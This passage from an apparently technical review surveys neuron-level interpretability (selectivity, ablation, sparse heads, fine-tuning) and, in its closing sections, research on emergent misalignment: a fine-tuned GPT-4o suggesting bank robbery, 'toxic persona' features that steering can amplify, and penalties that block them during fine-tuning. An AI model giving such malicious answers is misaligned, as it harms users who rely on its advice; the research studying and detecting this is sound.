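Among the best matches for the four prediction tasks, only those for birth defects and transport accidents were statistically significant, and the selectivity of those neurons was at most 0.73 out of 1. The researchers therefore found no "grandmother cells", the neuroscientists' name for neurons that respond to a single concept, such as a person's grandmother.

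The transport-accident neuron may represent something other than accidents. For patients who had been in an accident, its activation was most closely related to recent hospital stays, blood oxygen and the urgency score that staff assign on arrival. Knauer and Rodner suggest that it could be combining signs of a serious chest injury. If so, it should also respond to a patient who injured their chest in a fall.

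### Class, cue or quirk?

A neuron that is active mainly for one class may be detecting the class itself, a physical cue that usually accompanies it, or a quirk of the dataset. For example, suppose that a neuron is active for most of the women in a speech dataset and few of the men. Other recordings could help show why:

| What the neuron detects | Women in another dataset | Men with high voices | Women with low voices |
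|---|---|---|---|
| Female speakers | Active | Inactive | Active |
| High-pitched voices | Mostly active | Active | Inactive |
| The microphone that recorded most of the women | Depends on the microphone | Depends on the microphone | Depends on the microphone |

Kawamura and colleagues' comparison between VoxCeleb1 and CREMA-D corresponds to the first column of recordings. It makes it unlikely that the neurons respond to a quirk such as the microphone, but it can't show whether they respond to female speakers or to high-pitched voices. Kawamura and colleagues didn't test the unusual voices that could separate those two explanations.

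An earlier study suggests pitch is at least part of the answer. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied MelHuBERT, a self-supervised speech encoder. They looked separately for neurons that responded to one gender across most speech sounds and for neurons that responded to low, medium or high pitch. The two sets overlapped considerably, as one would expect if some "gender" neurons were responding to pitch. Another self-supervised encoder, wav2vec 2.0, had much less distinct patterns for both gender and pitch, so not every such encoder will have clear neurons for them.

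Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers and then removed the contribution of the neurons for one gender. Removing the "male" neurons raised the error rate by 22.4 percentage points for men and 2.2 for women. Removing the "female" neurons raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. These effects are large and specific, but neurons for low and high pitch could produce them too. Removing neurons can show that a network uses them, but not which of two related properties they detect. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) has since extended this work to neurons related to speaker identity.

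Physical cues would also explain why M2D learned about gender and pitch without labels. Encoding the pitch of a speaker's voice in the visible part of a recording helps the model predict the hidden part, because the pitch probably stays similar. The speaker's gender helps only through physical cues such as pitch. *AND* (2024), which used language models to describe neurons in audio networks, likewise found that the networks distinguish sounds by combining basic acoustic features rather than by using abstract concepts.

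The overlap between coughs and dogs fits this explanation, since both can be short, rough bursts of sound. But if Kawamura and colleagues are right about the background noise, the overlap between trains and wind comes from where people record trains rather than how trains sound. A neuron for wind would then look like a train neuron in one collection of recordings and fail to respond to trains recorded inside a station.

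Dataset quirks are harder to rule out for music genres, because GTZAN was the study's only genre dataset. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) catalogued the dataset's repeated clips, wrong labels and distortions. Repetition is a particular problem for this kind of search, because if the jazz clips include several copies of one recording, a neuron that responds to that recording will seem more specific to jazz than it is. Niizumi and colleagues tested M2D on a version that filters out such faults, but Kawamura and colleagues describe using all 1,000 clips to find the neurons.

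Zhao and colleagues tested emotion neurons more strictly, though in larger models that combine audio with language. They found neurons using one emotion dataset and switched them off while the model classified recordings from another. In all six combinations they tried, this still tended to impair recognition of the matching emotion most. The effect varied between datasets and was least reliable for neutral speech. Many of these neurons therefore don't depend on one dataset, but they could still be responding to cues, such as loudness, that accompany an emotion in every dataset.

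A neuron that responds to a cue can still help a linear head, because the head can combine it with other neurons. A linear head on M2D's frozen outputs does well on ESC-50, which includes both dogs and coughs, so the encoder as a whole probably distinguishes barks from coughs, even though some of its "cough" neurons don't.

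## Do class-specific neurons do the work of recognising the class?

A linear head that distinguishes barks from coughs may hardly use M2D's "cough" neurons, since some of them respond to both sounds. A neuron's contribution to recognising a class depends on how the later layers and the head use its activations.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, a head detects dogs from four encoder outputs. Its constant term is 0.5, and a positive score means "dog". Half the clips contain dogs, and each output has one value for all dog clips and one for all other clips. With all four outputs intact, dog clips score 1.5 and other clips score −1.5. The last two columns of the table show both scores (dog, other) when one output is fixed at zero or at its average.

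| Output | Activation: dog | Activation: other | Weight | Scores with output at zero | Scores with output at average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −0.5, −1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| R | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5, −2.5 | 1.0, −1.0 |
| S | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |

P is active only for dogs, but its weight is 0, so it contributes nothing. Q has exactly the same activations and contributes more than any other output to the gap between the two scores. The head needs only one of them because they carry the same information. If the encoder lost Q, a newly fitted head could use P instead. R is much less selective than P, yet it accounts for a third of the gap. S never changes, so it can't help identify dogs, but setting it to zero makes the head classify every clip as a dog.

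*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured one way neurons affect the output, through the attention layers above them. In a 12-layer CLIP transformer, only neurons in fairly late layers had a significant effect on the image's encoding in this way, and each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

### Zero or average?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a real case like output S. A small language model was given multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there is no sign that they carried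 the information that the answer to a particular question was Paris. The comparison with random neurons had not revealed this.

The difference can be just as large in general-purpose image encoders. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studied registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In a small DINOv3 model, zeroing the registers lowered a linear head's accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with average values, matched random noise or another image's registers left accuracy at about 62%. Registers aren't neurons, but zeroing any component whose activations are normally far from zero could be misleading in the same way.

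Fixing units at their averages can do more damage than zeroing them, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Those units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so later layers probably receive zeros often in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the two methods largely agree for groups of neurons in language models, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy drops.

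Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Take two inputs from opposite classes that are otherwise alike. If the neuron's activation is a for the input under test and a′ for its partner, replacing a with v is a dose of

λ = (v − m) / ((a − a′) / 2), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the neuron the opposite class's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a dog clip and 2 for a matching clip without a dog. Setting the activation to zero on the dog clip is a dose of −3, well beyond anything a clip without a dog would produce. If one clip in ten contains a dog, the average activation is 2.2, and using that average is a dose of −0.8, so the rest of the network receives nearly the value it would get from a clip without a dog.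 Only a value of 3, halfway between the two classes, removes the information without favouring either class.

### Comparisons and side effects

As with the ablations in M2D, random neurons are a fair comparison only if they come from the same layers as the selected neurons and are about as active. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a related comparison in a language model. Switching off the 28 neurons whose estimated impact differed most between examples of a task and random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact, or 28 random neurons, did almost no damage.

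Researchers also need to measure the effect on other classes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes the ideal result as a loss on the target concept with minimal disruption to others. For neurons that respond to several concepts, it proposes zeroing the neuron only when its activation falls in the range typical of the target. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and weakly to rain, this would remove its response to dogs but mostly keep its response to rain.

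### When other neurons make up for the loss

Ablating an important neuron may do little damage if other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of a language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that some later neurons always counteract the signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition to it. Suppose a neuron adds 4 points to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the earlier neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. To test this, the team had four language models judge whether statements were true, and varied how strongly they intervened on the one or two neurons that mattered most in each model. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded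 roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those counteracted the signal.

Another problem is that separate groups of neurons can carry the same information. Yavuz asked three language models questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("France" over "Paris") for 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with random neurons never did. For 17 of the 28, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change the preference, so a test of just one group could make it look like the only one responsible.

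The effects of single neurons can also be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated neurons' importance for reasoning separately on two halves of its data. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of about 100. In one exception, Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a single neuron in Llama 3 8B to the value it takes for the opposite verdict removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

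### Why the early studies disagreed

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* was an influential early challenge to the idea that selective neurons matter most. The researchers scored units with the selectivity index described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1, then zeroed them one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to reduce performance less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no correlation.

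Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but they also measured the loss for each class. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Failing completely on one of 365 classes would lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.3 points, so a large loss on a particular class can barely change the overall figure.

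For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any ablation, but removing random directions from the same layer lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less. Removing more selective units also tended to cause a larger drop on the worst-affected class.

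Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class's accuracy will drop. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this from a unit's selectivity for each class, then tested it on separately trained copies of the network. It was wrong for most units, though its 38% accuracy was far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, started from the damage instead of the selectivity. They took VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same kinds of place, and removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn. For each class, they ranked the units by how much this hurt accuracy on training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. For "ski resort", the results were as follows:

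| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other places (chance = 50%) | All 365 classes (chance = 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance.

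The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy by 9–10%, according to Feucht and Bau. None of the four is a "ski resort" neuron, since snow and trees also appear in many other places. Across the whole layer, units important to many classes matched nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none. A search only for neurons specific to ski resorts could therefore miss much of what the network uses to recognise them.

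These studies are compatible because a few units can be essential for one class while having little effect on the average over hundreds of classes. Training also affects how concentrated the information is. Zhou and colleagues retrained their network with dropout, randomly switching off half of this layer's units at each step. Removing any one unit then harmed recognition of individual classes much less.

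### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use its selective units. To find out whether a network needs to develop them at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed what the network minimises during training:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In ResNet18, an image network trained on 200 classes of small photographs (Tiny ImageNet), reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, and at a strong setting ResNet18's fell to about 25%.

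A network might reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective directions in each layer. These directions also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The exception matters for reused encoders, because a linear head can use a direction as easily as a single unit.

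Meta AI (2020), in a summary of the research, asks whether networks need class selectivity or only produce it as a by-product. The training experiments show that an image network can work well with much less selectivity in its individual units. Ablations by Zhou and colleagues suggest that many selective units do contribute in an ordinary network, which the training experiments don't rule out. Selectivity may also help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it matters during the first passes through the training data, which might explain why networks develop more of it than they seem to need later.

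### Tracing contributions through CLIP

All the image classifiers in these studies learned from class labels. There is less evidence for general-purpose encoders, although in M2D Kawamura and colleagues found that zeroing class-specific neurons had a more targeted effect than zeroing random ones. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, measured contributions more directly. They studied convolutional versions of CLIP, in which attention heads combine the last layer's activation maps into a single encoding. The contribution of one neuron through one attention head is

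(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) × v

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation at location i in the image, aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes to that location, and v is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at one location, where there is a butterfly, and 0 everywhere else. The neuron contributes 2v through a head that gives this location 40% of its attention, but nothing through a head that ignores the location, even though its activation is the same.

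The contributions of all the neuron-head pairs add up to the image's encoding, so the dot product of a pair's contribution with a linear classifier's weights gives that pair's share of the classifier's score. CLIP encodes text in the same space, so Bu and Gandelsman could also compare each pair's contribution with the encodings of words. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one attention head was largest for butterflies on clothing.

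The same neuron can have different effects through different heads. Reducing each neuron-head pair's contributions to a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. A minority of pairs made the important contributions. Keeping the top 20% and fixing the rest at their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

Bu and Gandelsman then used the pairs to segment images pixel by pixel. For each class name, they selected the 20,000 pairs that matched it best and multiplied a map of where each neuron was active by a map of where its attention head's contribution matched the name. The average IoU was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method on the same encoder. The attention heads contributed most of this, since their maps alone scored 24.7%, while the neuron maps alone scored 16.5%. With only 100 pairs per class, the combined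 score fell to 20.0%, so a few class-specific pairs were not enough. A method for CLIP's transformer version scores 40.1%, so the approach is more useful for understanding the encoder than for segmenting images.

They also used the pairs to monitor how a collection of car photographs changed from one model year to the next. For "yellow" and "convertible", they took the five best-matching pairs and measured how much these contributed to the encodings. The contributions correlated with the actual presence of yellow cars and convertibles at 0.85 and 0.71, respectively. This needs no new labels, so it could help people monitor changes in the data after a system is in use. But these are only two concepts, and CLIP's ordinary zero-shot labels might track them equally well. The method also covers only the last layer, and many pairs are still polysemantic.

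### Selectivity and causal effect in other encoders

Neurons with similarly high selectivity scores can still differ in other ways. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten CLIP neurons that scored almost exactly 1 on a selectivity scale from 0 to 1. Because the scores were nearly identical, Bocini also measured how far the image's encoding moved after zeroing or doubling each neuron's activation. This test shows whether a neuron affects the encoding, but not whether it helps with a particular task.

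Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, compared selectivity and causal effect in SARMAE, an encoder pretrained on satellite radar images. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes it harder for the model to reconstruct hidden parts of a scene. The researchers gave the model noisy images, replaced some neurons' activations with those from clean versions, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered:

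| Neurons restored to their clean values | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle | −2.5% |
| 64 neurons in the first MLP layer, chosen for their estimated effect on the reconstruction | 44.1% |
| 64 neurons in that layer whose activations speckle changed most | 29.1% |
| Random sets of 64 neurons in that layer | 0.2–5.1% |

Activations from a clean image of a different scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. The 64 effective neurons must therefore have carried information about the particular scene. Restoring those 64 while holding the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values preserved 96.5% of the improvement.

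A neuron that detects noise is a special case, because correcting it doesn't necessarily restore what the noise has hidden. A dog neuron is more likely to be useful, because it responds to what a dog detector has to recognise. But the experiment also shows how much a neuron's importance depends on the task. When Singh and Krishna switched from reconstruction to classifying land cover, restoring the same 64 neurons brought no clear gain, and only restoring the entire first MLP layer did.

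## What happens to neurons when the model is adapted to a new task?

A neuron can matter more for one task than another, even if the neuron itself doesn't change. For example, the 64 radar neurons helped reconstruct images but not classify land cover. If the encoder is frozen, a new task can change only how much each neuron matters. Fine-tuning also changes the neurons' weights, so a description that was correct before may be wrong afterwards.

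### Finding the outputs that a new head uses

An ordinary linear head gives some weight to nearly every output of the encoder, which makes it hard to see what the head relies on. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fitted heads in which most weights are exactly zero. They used a standard method called the elastic net, which minimises

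error + λ × [α × (sum of absolute weights) + (1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights)]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The absolute part is the one that produces zeros. In the simplest case, with a squared error and standardised, uncorrelated outputs, an output that would have had weight c without a penalty gets a weight of size

max(|c| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

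With λ = 0.1 and α = 1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. With α = 0, they shrink to 0.45 and 0.07, and neither reaches 0. Wong and colleagues fitted heads for a range of λ values and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

For ImageNet, about 20 of a network's 2,048 outputs per class were enough for good accuracy. The table compares ordinary and sparse heads that could use only their highest-weighted outputs (10 for ImageNet, 5 for film reviews) or only the rest:

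| Head | All outputs | Highest-weighted only | The rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the film reviews, so someone who read only the ordinary head's five largest weights would learn almost nothing about how it classifies them, whereas the sparse head does depend on its top five.

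People also understood the sparse heads better. Participants saw five of the outputs that a head used for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three pictures the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the ordinary one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

A sparse head also exposed a bias in a version of BERT that detects toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse head showed that the model now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments led the sparse head to classify 74.4% of them as non-toxic and the model's ordinary head to classify 62.2% of them as non-toxic.

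A sparse head, like a sparse probe, can leave out outputs that carry the same information as the ones it uses. In a transformer, finding the hidden neurons that produce the chosen outputs takes further work. Wong and colleagues' networks had also already learned the same tasks from labels. A sparse head on a self-supervised encoder with more entangled outputs may need many more of them per class.

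### Adding inputs without changing the weights

A third option, between freezing and fine-tuning, is to leave the encoder's weights alone but train a few extra tokens that are added to every input. Each neuron then applies the same weights as before to slightly different inputs. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied one such method, MaPLe, which adds trained tokens to both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder.

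They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 learned features on the second-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. For 11 classification tasks, they compared the features that were most active for each class before and after adaptation. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Features high before and after | High only before | High only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
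| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Food | 84.9% | 87.3% | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

(The feature counts are averages per class.)

For flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in the most active features. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. When they limited both models to the same small number of top features for each class, the adapted one classified more accurately. EuroSAT was the exception, perhaps because its satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs.

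The new connections don't necessarily help with classes left out of training. MaPLe trained on half of each task's classes, and its accuracy on the other half of EuroSAT's classes fell from 62.4% to 55.8%.

The finding is convincing for features the autoencoder can represent. But its dictionary came from unadapted CLIP, so a concept that CLIP lacked could show up only as a mixture of existing features. Lim and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, which can change the encoder far more.

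### Early studies of fine-tuning

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) looked for knowledge of grammar in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet before and after fine-tuning. They treated each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron. For each model, they ranked the neurons from all layers by how much a probe relied on them to identify parts of speech, then trained new probes on only the top or bottom 5%.

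The top 5% still gave at least 94.7% accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning, so the models hadn't forgotten grammar. The bottom 5% changed much more:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on sentiment | After training on question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.3% | 60.4% | 84.3% |
| XLNet | 91.2% | 35.2% | 10.3% |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful coordinates contained plenty of grammatical information. Fine-tuning removed much of this redundancy from RoBERTa and XLNet, and left their most useful coordinates mainly in lower layers, but it hardly changed BERT. Three models of similar design, fine-tuned with the same settings, can therefore differ greatly in how many of their coordinates' old labels still apply.

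In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that a model can keep an ability it no longer shows. They trained small transformers mainly to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

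Fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step) apparently left the models' earlier ability to count "a" in place and added a thin layer of new processing, which the researchers call a "wrapper". Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the earlier ability and damaged the new one. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation more.

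They also took models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. One fine-tuned model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. The training loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

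If these results hold for larger models, a neuron's label may still be right after the behaviour connected with it has disappeared.

### Newer comparisons of models before and after training

Recent studies of language models seem to give conflicting results on how much stays the same after adaptation. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) lists the 200 neurons most involved in each of three tasks, such as naming capitals, for two base models and for the versions trained to follow instructions. Only 8–29% of the neurons listed for a base model were also listed for its instruction-trained version. *SAEPO* (2026), by contrast, reports that 94.3–97.1% of a model's 1,000 most frequently active learned features were still in the top 1,000 after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

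These figures measure different things. The most frequently active features are probably general ones used for almost any text, while a list of task neurons can change a lot if many neurons have similar scores. An overlap of 8% is still far more than expected by chance. In the smaller model, a Llama with one billion parameters, more than 80% of the selected neurons were in the last three layers, which contain about 24,600 neurons. Two random sets of 200 from those layers would share fewer than two neurons on average, but the real lists shared between 17 and 39. A neuron that drops off the list may still respond to the same inputs as before.

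The type of training also affects how a model's features change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared three versions of the same model with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several models. Fine-tuning on example answers created many features that were strong mainly in the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared features and changed how strongly the model used them.

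Crosscoders can miss changes, though. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that only a few features can be active at once, and that training tends to favour features the models share. A small change from narrow fine-tuning may therefore get no feature of its own, even if it has a large effect on behaviour. If a study finds few new features, this bias may be part of the reason.

*H-Neurons* (2025) examined neurons whose activity is associated with a language model making things up. These neurons already existed in the base models, and in most models instruction training changed their weights less than those of other neurons. But activation sizes often shifted considerably, so a threshold set on one version of a model was unreliable on the other. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found that about 3% of neurons were specific to reasoning both before and after a model was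 trained to reason. This is weaker evidence of stability, because they could be different neurons before and after training.

### Can language neurons improve transfer?

If we know which neurons respond to Hindi, we might be able to use them to improve a model's Hindi. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, then tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. They found each language's neurons with LAPE, the entropy score, and with a second method based on high activations.

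During the test, the target language's neurons were fixed at values typical of Wikipedia text in that language. Fixing the neurons LAPE selected in Llama at their average values raised accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. In Mistral Nemo, fixing neurons at their 90th-percentile values instead cut accuracy in Hindi from 76.1% to 66.9%. On a Chinese question-answering task, fixing Llama's neurons at their averages reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10% when the neurons were selected by LAPE, but increased it to 61% when they were selected by the other method.

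Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and also carry information about the task. Fixing a neuron at one value for every token would erase that information, even if the value is a typical one for Hindi.

Fine-tuning the language neurons and no other neurons brought no improvement, and fine-tuning random neurons instead gave similar results. But every version of this experiment also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task, so it is a weak test of whether training language neurons can help.

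A more successful attempt, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, trained only the weights of language neurons, on up to 100 million tokens of text in the target language. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over 12 languages, on a mixture of translation, reading and classification tasks:

| Weights trained | Target-language tasks | General tasks in English |
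|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| All | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA (small additions to the MLP weights) | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| Random neurons | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 33.0 | 63.0 |

The main difference from Mondal and colleagues' study is probably the data. They gave their models no task examples in the target language, whereas here the neurons were trained on a large amount of new text.

It's less clear that the neurons' specificity explains the gain. The random neurons came evenly from all layers, but most language neurons are in the upper ones. Training random neurons may do more damage because some of them are in early layers, which all later layers depend on. The poor result from training all the weights also suggests that the setup was badly suited to full fine-tuning.

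There is another reason language-specific neurons may be the wrong ones to adjust. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a text's encoding between a region used for one language and a region shared by many. Since many of these neurons aren't specific to a language, LAPE would tend to miss them. Selecting neurons from the test's own data doesn't seem to help either. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found no improvement from this on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, although the small dataset may have made the selection unreliable.

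### Persona features

Learned features have been more useful for understanding how narrow training affects other behaviour. Fine-tuning a chatbot to write insecure code or give bad advice in one field can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

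Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data.
2. They gave 44 test prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
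4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether this reduced the misalignment.

The most effective feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches the model about many kinds of character. The fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely, along with other bad behaviour.

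The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This wasn't a fully independent test, because the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. A more impressive result is that when the team mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

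This is the best evidence here that looking inside a model can give early warning of a change that ordinary tests miss. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise that those four mattered.

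Later work supports the finding in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a group of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then compares interventions on that group with interventions on random groups of the same size. Both steps make it more likely that the directions are a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of it.

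### Blocking features during fine-tuning

If a few features carry the unwanted change, a developer could try to stop fine-tuning from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B, selected by a procedure similar to Wang and colleagues'. During fine-tuning they minimised

task loss + λ × (average penalty per token)

For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is (z − z₀)² if its activation z is above its activation z₀ in the original model, and 0 otherwise. For example, an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the penalty, while a decrease from 0.5 to 0.3 adds nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, only decreases are penalized.

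The training data was bad financial advice, which the model was meant to learn to give without becoming malicious in general. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, but with the strong penalty 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the blocked one avoided most of this incoherence and still reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%.

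Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data came from other fields, such as law and health. Across six fields, one setting of λ reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features gave little or no benefit.

With longer training, however, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

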